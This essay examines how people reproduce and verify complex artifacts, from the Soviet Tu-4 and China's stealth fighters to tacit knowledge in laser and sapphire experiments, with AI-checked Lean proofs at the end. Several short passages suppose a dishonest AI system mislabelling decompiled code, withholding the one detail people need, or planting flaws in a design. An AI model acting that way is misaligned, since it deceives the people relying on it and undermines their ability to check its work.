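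Tupolev's engineers had to do more than copy the bomber's shapes. American mills rolled the aluminum for its skin to thicknesses measured in inches, while Soviet mills worked in millimeters. A sixteenth of an inch is about 1.59 millimeters, so a mill that offered only 1.5 and 2 millimeters could supply a sheet 6 percent too thin or 26 percent too thick. Using the thicker sheet throughout would have made the bomber too heavy to perform as intended, and using the thinner one throughout would have weakened it, so the engineers worked out how much strength each part needed and chose accordingly. The finished aircraft came within 1 percent of its intended weight. They also had to work out the composition of unfamiliar materials and change Soviet production methods to make equivalents of them. Plastics, radar and the fire-control system, which used analog computers to aim the guns remotely, gave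 them the most trouble.

Stalin had demanded an exact copy because he reasoned that changing one part would force changes in others. When suppliers proposed their own products, Tupolev insisted on the Boeing sample. He was also cautious for personal reasons, since the secret police had arrested him in 1937 on absurd charges and he knew that their chief might treat any alteration as treason.

The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber differed from the original mainly in its guns and engines. Its engines came from a Soviet industry that had built licensed versions of American Wright engines for years, and they had some of the same early faults as the B-29's Wright engines. "Our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones," the director of the Tupolev Museum told an audience in Washington. CBS News counts this among the flaws that the Soviets copied, but the engines' common origin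 in earlier Wright designs may explain the fires equally well.

The Soviets called their copy the Tu-4, and the first one flew on May 19, 1947. Three appeared at a Moscow air show on August 3. Western observers hoped that these were the interned B-29s, but then a passenger version flew past, which could not have been one of them. Soviet factories built about 850 Tu-4s.

Tupolev started with much more than a captured aircraft. Soviet designers had led the world in large bombers in the 1930s, and he was already working on a strategic bomber of his own, though it was behind schedule and lacked essential equipment. His engineers were a few years behind Boeing but worked from the same science, and they could see what each major system was for, even where Soviet industry had never made anything like it. Because their aircraft flew, they could find out how any part behaved in use. Campbell's experts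 had good laboratories but none of these advantages.

The project also modernized the whole Soviet aircraft industry, from the design bureaus down to minor parts suppliers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In this case, people learned to make advanced machines partly by copying one they could not have designed at the time.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this feat has become harder to repeat. The paper disputes the common assumption that a rising power can catch up cheaply in military technology by copying the leader, and compares two attempts.

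In 1906 Britain commissioned the *Dreadnought*, a battleship with the firepower of two or three older ones. Germany matched it in three to five years, although its own leaders hindered the effort. German yards had known of the concept since 1903 but kept producing obsolete designs until late 1905, and the head of the navy, Alfred von Tirpitz, obstructed research on the turbines that drove the new ships. Germany also had just over ten years' experience of building warships. But it could draw on strong civilian industries. The steelmaker Krupp produced 6-inch armor that protected a ship about as well as 8-inch British armor, and the chemical industry supplied better propellants. By 1910–11 even German firms without a foreign partner were building modern turbines. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, according to the Gillis' figures, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells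 hit their targets.

Their second case is China's attempt to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including stealth fighter designs and blueprints. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117, an older stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999, recruited Western engineers, and bought foreign engines and radars to study. It started work on its J-20 fighter in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017, but the Gillis still judged it inferior in 2019. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, and one exploded in a ground test in 2015. In November 2018, three of the four J-20s at China's main air show flew with Russian engines. The Gillis cite estimates that a J-20 cost $100 million to $120 million and an F-22 about $143 million, so access to foreign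 work saved China at most 30 percent per aircraft.

The Gillis explain the difference by complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two components may interfere with each other, and n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

500 components → about 125,000 pairs

300,000 components → about 45 billion pairs

Most of these pairs never interact, but somebody has to know which ones do. Tolerances have also shrunk. Three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can spoil a stealth aircraft's concealment from radar. Mauro Gilli told Gady in an interview for *The Diplomat* that a part can be perfect by itself and still corrode because of the metal next to it, and that stolen designs may be out of date or leave out how to produce a material.

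On this account, complexity makes copying harder in two ways. First, the copier needs a far larger and more specialized industry before it can use a foreign design. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union obtained information through spies on how to make quiet American submarine propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Second, the knowledge that designs omit is now spread across large organizations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, so a rival gains very little by recruiting one of them.

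Japan had more success copying foreign battleships in the early 1900s than it had with foreign fighter jets decades later. In 1905 it still relied mostly on British-made warships, but by 1912–13 it commissioned two battleships that were faster and larger than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s, when Japan was a leader in high technology and had collaborated with the United States for decades, it developed the F-2 fighter from the American F-16. The F-2 was no better than the F-16 and cost at least twice as much. The United States has trouble reproducing even its own weapons. It stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and a study commissioned six years later found that restarting production would cost $10 billion.

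These cases support the claim that access to designs is worth less than it used to be, but they are weaker evidence that complexity alone is responsible. China also started further behind. Germany began with world-class steel and chemical industries, while China's experience of building combat aircraft was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. The verdict on the J-20 also relies partly on inference. The Gillis had little information on its radar and data processing, so they judged them from reported trouble with its flight-control software. They also took the J-20's small forward wings as a sign of poor design, but an outside observer couldn't distinguish poor design from a deliberate choice to put less weight on stealth.

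### The reply, and how the prediction has held up

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange with the Gillis in the same journal, International Security. Horowitz had earlier taken a view close to the one the Gillis attack. In passages they quote, he wrote that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and warned that militaries might soon be able to "quickly reverse engineer systems built by other countries". Cases from the early twentieth century support his view, as does the Tu-4. The dispute is over whether those cases are still relevant to machines with hundreds of thousands of interacting parts.

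Another critic, Robert Farley, pointed out that China might be behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. The Gillis answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that being second may be worth little in this field, because a stealth aircraft has to evade the enemy's sensors and a small defect can reveal it. That answer limits how far their conclusion extends, because people who reproduce an AI-made artifact will often need it only to work. A copied water pump that is 95 percent as good as the original still pumps water, even though a fighter that is 95 percent as good as its rival may lose every battle.

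The Gillis predicted that China would not easily erode American superiority "any time soon", and they told Gady that imitation was harder than before but not impossible. China has made clear progress since. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* describes a Chinese military display in which three transport aircraft flew with the country's first home-built high-bypass engine. Fighters use a different type of engine, so this is only indirect evidence about the J-20's engine problems. China unveiled a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024, but it has released no detailed performance data, according to 19FortyFive, a defense news site. By June 2026 the debate had partly shifted to numbers of aircraft, as the title of 19FortyFive's *China's J-20 And J-35A Stealth Fighters Don't Have To Beat The F-22* (2026) suggests.

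The prediction that theft would not provide a shortcut has therefore held up, though it is hard to judge from outside whether China has since caught up by sustained effort. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) summarizes a US Air Force analysis by Major Derek Ecklebe, which describes a different shortfall. Ecklebe argues that China mistook advanced technology for the foundation of American success, when the key was how American forces combined stealth with everything else in an air campaign. The US Air Force has an interest in that conclusion, but the general point is plausible, since taking an aircraft apart doesn't reveal how an organization uses it.

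### Former employees and a chipmaking machine

An object's makers can supply some of the information that the object doesn't contain. Making the most advanced computer chips requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each machine fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, producing a plasma that emits light of a very short wavelength. Almost every material, including glass, absorbs this light, so the machine has to steer it with extremely smooth mirrors in a vacuum. Export controls have kept ASML from selling any of these machines to China.

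Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, and people familiar with the project told Reuters that reverse engineering ASML's machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers' knowledge. The prototype also used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. About a hundred recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them while a camera at each desk recorded the work. Tupolev's teams did similar work with pencils and scales. The prototype was much larger than ASML's machine and filled most of a factory floor. It produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

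The report relies on unnamed sources. A machine that makes the right light may also still be years from making chips at a useful rate. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips. Still, the case suggests that access to the people who built a machine can partly make up for not having one to copy. The former employees could explain what the mirrors had to do, but somebody still had to make mirrors that good, and precision optics was reportedly among the weakest parts of the project.

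### Roman concrete

People can also struggle to explain artifacts made by people who knew much less than they do. Roman builders mixed lime, volcanic ash, rock and water into a concrete that has lasted about two thousand years in some harbors and buildings, while much modern concrete needs repair within decades. The Romans had no modern chemistry, yet researchers with electron microscopes have argued for decades about why the material lasts.

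Roman concrete has small white lumps of lime throughout, which many researchers had attributed to careless mixing. In 2023 a team that included Admir Masic of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the lumps came from a deliberate method, in which builders added quicklime, a highly reactive form of lime, directly to the mix, heating it. When water enters a crack, it dissolves some of the lime, which then recrystallizes and fills the crack. The team made concrete with and without quicklime, cracked the samples and ran water through them. Within two weeks the cracks in the quicklime samples had sealed, while water kept flowing through the others. The Roman architect Vitruvius, however, had described builders combining the lime with water first. Masic and other researchers later reported dry heaps of quicklime already mixed with ash at an unfinished building site in Pompeii, which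 supports the team's account for that site at least.

The comparison with modern concrete is partly unfair, because the Roman structures that collapsed are no longer there to study, and modern builders use steel reinforcement that rusts. Even so, the researchers did not quickly work out the recipe, although they knew more chemistry than the Romans. They had plenty of samples, but they could not question the makers, and the written instructions suggested a different recipe. They also had no quick test of durability. Crushing a block of concrete measures its strength, but nobody can wait two thousand years to find out whether a new batch lasts as long. The two-week experiment therefore tested one proposed mechanism for durability instead of durability itself.

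### Rebuilding the source code of games

With software, by contrast, a copier can test an attempt at once. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions. Companies usually sell only the instructions. The translation discards the programmers' comments and most of the names they gave to things, so the product is hard to understand or change. Hobbyists have long rebuilt the source code of old games by hand, in a process called decompilation. In its strictest form, someone guesses at the source code of one function, compiles the guess, compares the result with the same piece of the original game, and revises the guess until every instruction matches.

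By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI agents to reverse engineer video games, as 404 Media reported that month in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. Rebuilding a commercial game had previously taken volunteer teams years. On October 15 the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, from the same month, explains that the task suits AI agents because a computer can automatically check the result against the original. An agent can therefore make thousands of bad guesses without wasting anyone's time, and, as with a certificate, people don't have to trust it.

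AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products also appeared, but they were only mostly functional. A clone that behaves like the original without matching its instructions has to pass a much vaguer test, since nobody can try everything a user might do with a word processor.

In these cases AI systems copied human work, so they provide little evidence about whether people could copy the work of a far more capable maker. They do show how much an easy, exact test can speed up copying. But an exact match doesn't verify comments or most names, because the compiler discards them. An AI agent could label a function "save game" when it does something else, and the rebuilt program would still match, so people could have an exact copy and be misled about how it works.

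### The cases side by side

| Case | Size of the gap | Access to originals | Access to makers | Copier's industrial base | Test available | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell's missile (imagined) | Nearly 30 years | One, 90 percent intact | None | Good laboratories, unsuitable factories | None that worked for the engine | Not stated | Resistors only |
| *Dreadnought*, Germany | A few years | Limited | Limited; one British firm built turbines in Germany | Strong steel and chemicals | Sea and gunnery trials, later battle | 3–5 years | Equal, better in parts |
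| B-29, Soviet Union | A few years | Four aircraft, three flyable | None | Large bombers, licensed American engines | Comparison with a flying original | About 2 years | About 850 aircraft |
| F-22, China | Decades at the start | Stolen files, an F-117 wreck | Some Western engineers | 1950s–60s Soviet designs, improving quickly | Flight tests without an F-22 | About 20 years | In service; judged inferior in 2019 |
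| Chipmaking machine, China | About two decades | Parts of older machines | Former employees | Large, but weak in precision optics | Whether it makes working chips | Unfinished | Light, but no chips by late 2025 |
| Roman concrete | Copiers far ahead | Many ruins | None; ancient texts | Far better than the makers' | No quick test of durability | Decades of research | A supported explanation |
| Commercial games, AI agents | None in the relevant skill | Perfect digital copies | None needed | Compilers and computers | Automatic and exact | Formerly years, now much less | Rebuilt source code |

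The size of the gap alone does not predict the result. People with far more advanced technology than the Romans struggled to explain Roman concrete, while the Soviet Union copied a bomber that its own industry could not have designed in the same time. Copying succeeded fastest when the copiers had a complete original, could compare their work with it, and already had most of the necessary industry. These conditions tend to occur together, so seven cases are too few to show how much each one mattered. Historians are also more likely to write about successful copies than about captured machines that engineers gave up on.

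### Makers who did not set out to mislead

Humans made every machine in this record, including the missile that Campbell imagined arriving from the future. The copiers could usually learn the same physics from the same books, and other people had already taken most of the steps between the copiers' own machines and the one they were copying. A far more capable AI system might skip many of those steps, and its recipients would then be more like Campbell's experts than like Tupolev. But the record may be too discouraging in another way, because Boeing did nothing to help Tupolev, whereas a cooperative AI system could answer questions and redesign a device to suit the sheet metal that local mills produce.

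Several of the makers kept secrets, but nothing suggests that any of them designed the object itself to mislead people who took it apart. Tupolev's method would have given little protection against such a design. His factories had orders not to deviate from the American original, and his bureau judged each part by its likeness to it. If Boeing had hidden a weakness in a wing fitting, Soviet workers would probably have copied it into every plane, and the inspectors would have approved the fitting because it matched. Automatic comparison of a rebuilt game with the original has the same limitation. If it shows that the two programs are identical, any fault planted in the original is also in the copy.

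## Field studies of skill that instructions leave out

Boeing gave Tupolev no help with his copy of the B-29, but sociologists have studied cases in which the makers published their results, let visitors in and answered questions. Skilled people still had trouble reproducing the work, often because neither side knew what information was missing.

### Polanyi and Collins on tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century. He summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, he also had a political purpose. Polanyi opposed state planning of science, and if research depends on knowledge that only researchers have, politicians and officials are badly placed to direct it. People can reject the politics and still accept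 the observation. Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they stay upright, and children don't learn to ride from a list of instructions.

The sociologist Harry Collins applied the idea to laboratory work and later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, because they want to keep it secret, lack the space or don't realize anyone needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill gained through training, such as a cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by taking part, as they learn what counts as a polite reply in their own language. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans say scientists need the somatic kind to build and handle experimental equipment. In a *Q&A* with Physics Today (2021), Collins compared science as a whole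 to learning a language or a culture.

A more capable or more generous writer could supply much of the relational tacit knowledge that instructions leave out, but no text can give its reader manual skill.

### A laser that nobody built from written sources

In early 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could build the simpler version in a few days. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, considered it a good test case because it was easy to tell whether a laser worked. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members about where they had got their information. He later visited the North American laboratories that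 had supplied it.

None of the scientists Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken in someone who had worked in one. Four of the twelve transfers of information he mapped involved a person moving for a long period. Many scientists who made shorter visits failed when they returned home and had to call or go back.

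Part of the trouble was that scientists wrote the early articles to get credit for being first, not to help readers, and kept details back. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. One scientist described having always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Visitors who didn't know what to ask therefore missed important details.

The failures therefore don't prove that no text could have been enough, and Collins doesn't claim that they do. But complete openness would not have solved the problem, because the successful laboratories didn't fully understand their own lasers. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory needed previous experience to realize that another group's laser depended on a property of its transformer that people then considered insignificant. Scientists also worried about things that didn't matter. One source laboratory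 handed over equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow them couldn't overcome the difficulties. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

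One later article came much closer to a full set of instructions. It included scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and directions for making a special tool. When an American university laboratory decided to follow it, its members first telephoned the authors to ask whether the stated tolerances were correct. After the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminum and to have a different workshop make them. Collins published his account before anyone knew whether their laser worked. Still, the call suggests that even very detailed instructions can leave questions that a short conversation will settle.

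### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Physicists who were designing detectors for gravitational waves wanted mirrors made of a material that rings for a very long time when struck. They measure this with the quality factor, Q:

Q = π × (vibrations per second) × (seconds for the vibration to fade to 37 percent of its starting size)

A team at Moscow State University under Vladimir Braginsky reported quality factors for sapphire of up to 400 million. For about twenty years, nobody elsewhere got above roughly 50 million. A crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second would fade in 53 minutes at the higher value and in under seven minutes at the lower one.

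To make the measurement, someone hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and records how fast the vibration dies away. Energy also leaks out through the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and every leak lowers the reading, so a low value could mean poor sapphire or poor technique. Western scientists also wondered whether the Russians simply had better crystals.

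Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a Glasgow University group that finally measured a high Q in sapphire. Its members spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian experimenter, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it without measuring a Q above 20 million. In June 1999, after another week with Checkhov and a new piece of sapphire, they measured more than 100 million. They then got a similar result with an American crystal, and one of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

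Some of what the Glasgow group had learned could easily have gone into an article. Checkhov used a much shorter thread and, for trial runs, a much poorer vacuum, which halved the preparation time and allowed more attempts. He also used fine Chinese silk, while the Glasgow group had been using steel piano wire. A book by the Moscow team had already mentioned that the thread needed a film of fat, such as pork fat, but nobody could put the right amount into words. One experimenter judged it by looking at the band of grease the thread left on the crystal. Checkhov sometimes greased the silk by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Members of the Glasgow group copied the ear method and found that only some of them had suitable skin, so they recorded in their notebooks whose grease they had used on each run.

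They also learned how long to keep trying. They had tended to accept a value if several runs in a morning produced it, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for days. Collins proposes that scientists routinely report how many attempts a result first took and how many it takes them now. Without this information, people may give up too soon and conclude that the result is impossible, just as someone who expects to learn to ride a bicycle in one minute may decide after five that it can't be done.

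The Glasgow group persisted through months of failure because they trusted Checkhov, although they had never seen him obtain a high value. When they told him about their poor results with the sapphire he had left, he checked the Moscow notebooks and reported that this piece was not as good as he had said. Collins points out that if someone claiming paranormal powers made a similar excuse, people would treat it almost as disproof. The group's trust came from a week of watching him work, during which his predictions about each adjustment kept coming true, and it turned out to be justified.

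### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether tacit knowledge also matters in a project far larger than those involving lasers and crystals, when governments are ready to pay almost anything for success. In a 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996), they challenge the common belief that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. They argue that if designing and making these weapons depends partly on skill that people pass on in person, a gap of perhaps two generations could destroy that skill. Later engineers would have the old documents but would have to reinvent much of the rest.

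Researchers interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. The laboratories had spent decades putting their knowledge into computer models, some as long as a million lines of code. But the designers regarded the models as approximations and said that knowing when to trust them took experience. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Estimates of the number of experienced designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy. One designer tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

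These people had a stake in the answer. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and their case was stronger if judgment mattered and testing was needed to maintain it. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but add that the minority who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

Later weapons programs provide evidence that doesn't depend on the designers' word. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American design, which it set out to copy. The work took four years, slightly longer than the original project, whereas Soviet engineers copied the B-29 bomber in about two. The scientist in charge of the design asked for 70 people, and officials questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb.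 They wrote a working manual from memory, but building a British bomb still took five years. In 1944 British planners expected atomic research of all kinds to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 it had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

The times are hard to interpret because these countries also had to build an entire industry to produce the materials, and Britain had far less money than the United States. A better comparison might be Livermore, a second American laboratory founded in 1952, which had access to existing materials and to Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests failed, but Livermore had tried something new instead of copying, so the failures don't show that the documents were inadequate for making a copy. The first tests in other countries all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against the strongest version of their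 view.

They also concede that anyone starting now knows the task is possible, which the first designers did not, that some of the relevant skills survive in other industries, and that a cruder effort might need less skill than the large state programs on record. Livermore once asked three physicists with no weapons experience to produce a design from unclassified sources, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes, but they worked only on paper, so the exercise hardly tested the skills at issue. Dennis concludes that a program without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. This moderate view fits the evidence better than "uninvention" does. More recent work, such as *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a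 whole system of materials, institutions and skills.

### Fogbank

An organization can have trouble reproducing even its own work. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American warheads. The United States stopped making it and dismantled the plant after a decision in the early 1990s. In 2000 officials decided to resume production to refurbish an old warhead. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the responsible agency lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank. Production problems cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year.

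Agency officials denied the common story that the government had forgotten the recipe, but conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the work. Their statement, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), also quotes auditors who said that the agency had kept few records in the 1980s and that almost all the experts had left. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, an article in a Los Alamos journal confirmed that most of the original workers were no longer available and that their successors had reconstructed the process from historical records.

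These accounts differ less than they seem to, because an organization can have a recipe that nobody there can carry out. Bad management also contributed. The agency planned to practice in a small pilot plant while it built the full-sized one, but it did not follow that plan, and it opened the new plant about a year late. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning contributed at least as much to the trouble as the lack of trained workers did. The two explanations overlap, because the pilot plant would have been the place to rebuild the missing skill.

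The agency began producing Fogbank successfully again in spring 2008 and described the new material as at least as good as the old. Better records might have made this easier. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says that detailed production records from another closed weapons plant still help its staff make better decisions. But those staff already work in the field, so they bring considerable skill to reading the records.

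### Whether a more capable maker would change this

A cooperative AI system could remove several obstacles described in these studies. It would have no page limit and no reason to withhold details for a later article. It could write instructions for the particular workshop that will use them and answer questions at any hour. With a camera, it could watch the work and point out that the thread is too long, much as Checkhov did. It might also redesign the artifact so that skill matters less, for example by finding the banister rail before anyone spends six months on precision machining.

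Technicians have often reduced the need for skill in this way. According to Dennis, the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once depended on finding the one person in each laboratory with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Collins calls such packaged methods "turnkey" and lists them among the ways difficult procedures become routine. But people can use a turnkey machine without being able to reproduce it, so they may still depend on its supplier.

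An AI system may lack the practical experience needed to write better instructions. Checkhov could help because he had spent years hanging crystals on threads. An AI system that designed a device by calculation may never have built one, so it could not draw on experience to tell people how many attempts to expect or what the right amount of grease looks like. It might predict some of this from theory, and a system far more capable than people might predict most of it, but even the laser builders could not have named every detail that mattered to their own working lasers. Robots could give an AI system practical experience, but people might be unable to copy the skills the robots acquired.

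The recipients also have to become competent, which takes time even with a good teacher. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, who were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time. They worked on a sequence of laboratory tasks without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In the group with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

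Novices got much more help from language models when the work stayed on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that they answered about four times as accurately with the models as with the internet alone. This contrast is consistent with novices at the bench partly lacking skill, but the two studies used different people and tasks. So few people in either group finished the laboratory trial that it could easily have missed a useful effect, and AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. The trial also tested beginners, whereas a government or company would give an important AI-produced design to experienced engineers.

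Partial help can leave a procedure unreliable. Suppose a procedure has twenty steps and a worker gets each one right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. The whole procedure then succeeds only 12 percent of the time. If an AI adviser makes fifteen of the steps foolproof but can't help with the five that require practiced skill, the success rate rises to 59 percent. The worker still fails about two times in five, always because of errors in those five steps, so practicing them would now help more than any further explanation.

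An untrustworthy maker adds a problem that none of the Glasgow physicists faced. When people fail to make a difficult device work, they can blame their own technique or the design. The physicists correctly blamed themselves and kept going. A dishonest AI system could exploit that patience by insisting that the design is sound and that people need another month of practice. It could also answer every question truthfully but never mention the one thing they needed to ask about, as some of the laser laboratories did. People would be better protected if they could first build something simpler with the same techniques, since success would show that their skill was adequate.

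### Where missing skill matters most

Tacit knowledge is the greatest obstacle to reproducing a physical artifact. People need trained workers and a way to keep them in practice, even with a perfect design and an honest maker. The Fogbank case suggests that training should start while someone who has done the work is still available or, if the maker is an AI system, while people still have access to it.

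Verifying a physical artifact can also take skill. In the sapphire dispute, Western laboratories could not check the Russian claim for twenty years because they could not yet measure well enough, whereas anyone with ordinary laboratory equipment could tell whether a TEA laser worked. People who commission designs from an AI system would therefore do well to ask for requirements they can test with methods they have already mastered. Safe deployment takes skill too, because someone has to operate and maintain the device. One of the laser scientists told Collins that big lasers worked perhaps one day in five, unpredictably. The operator of such a machine has to be able to recognize when it is not working properly.

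Much less of this applies to programs and formal proofs, because anyone can copy the file, and a copied program runs just as well for someone who doesn't understand it. Collins argues that even algebra depends on unwritten rules, such as knowing that an x in chalk means the same as an x in print. Someone checking a formal proof in Lean doesn't have to supply these rules at each step, because Lean's developers have already fixed what its symbols mean. People still need skill to write the specification, and more skill to change the program or prove the next theorem, since mathematicians also understand a good deal that they have never written down.

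## Machine-checked proofs that nobody has read

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest test so far of whether people can rely on a formal proof when it is far too long to read and an AI system did much of the work.

### A release without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(s). When the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to other complex numbers in a standard way. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of those zeros determine how far the count of primes below a given number can differ from a smooth estimate.

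When Alpöge announced the proof on November 20, he released only the Lean code. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the code was about seven times as long as Mathlib and that only one of its files contained comments. Volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument needed 6.6 percent of it. The rest built the tools for that argument, including established theories that nobody had put into Lean.

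Alpöge said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that the figure was a joke and that he had made the proof long on purpose. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, but he released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics in it. Mathematicians assessing a long proof usually start from an outline and question the author, but neither would have helped them much here.

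Even so, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. The release proves both the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding statement for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions on the Xena blog for anyone given AI-generated Lean code. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? The communities organized their certification around these questions.

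In ordinary notation, the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis reads:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, while Lean requires every function to have some value everywhere. The "n + 1" is there because Lean's natural numbers start at zero, which Buzzard's misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem does not account for. The more dangerous kind of slip makes a statement too easy to prove. If changing a single symbol in the Riemann statement allowed n to be any complex number, every s would equal −2(n + 1) for some n. The conditions would exclude every s, and a few lines of Lean would prove a theorem that looked like the Riemann hypothesis but had no content.

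People had good reason to think that nobody had made such a slip. The project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) added the statement to Mathlib more than a year before the proof appeared, so the people who wrote it could not have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. The project also used its definitions of the functions to prove a known theorem about primes, which would probably have been impossible if those definitions had been wrong. Experts in Lean and number theory had also examined the statement.

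Compiling the code, which means having Lean process every file and report any errors, takes a lot of hardware. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an AI system had written a Lean version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. For comparison, Hales says that people needed about 20 work-years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, in about 500,000 lines. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the Fermat code, his computer ran out of memory, and he told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

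Buzzard had also put the code in a sandbox first, because Lean files can run programs while they compile and could in theory delete everything on a computer. So even checking a proof can be unsafe if whoever produced it is hostile.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records the checks that Andrew Sutherland ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. All 175,187 modules (Lean files) compiled without errors on the day of the release. Within a day, dozens of other people had also compiled them and produced the same exported proof, a plain data file that unpacks to about 62 gigabytes.

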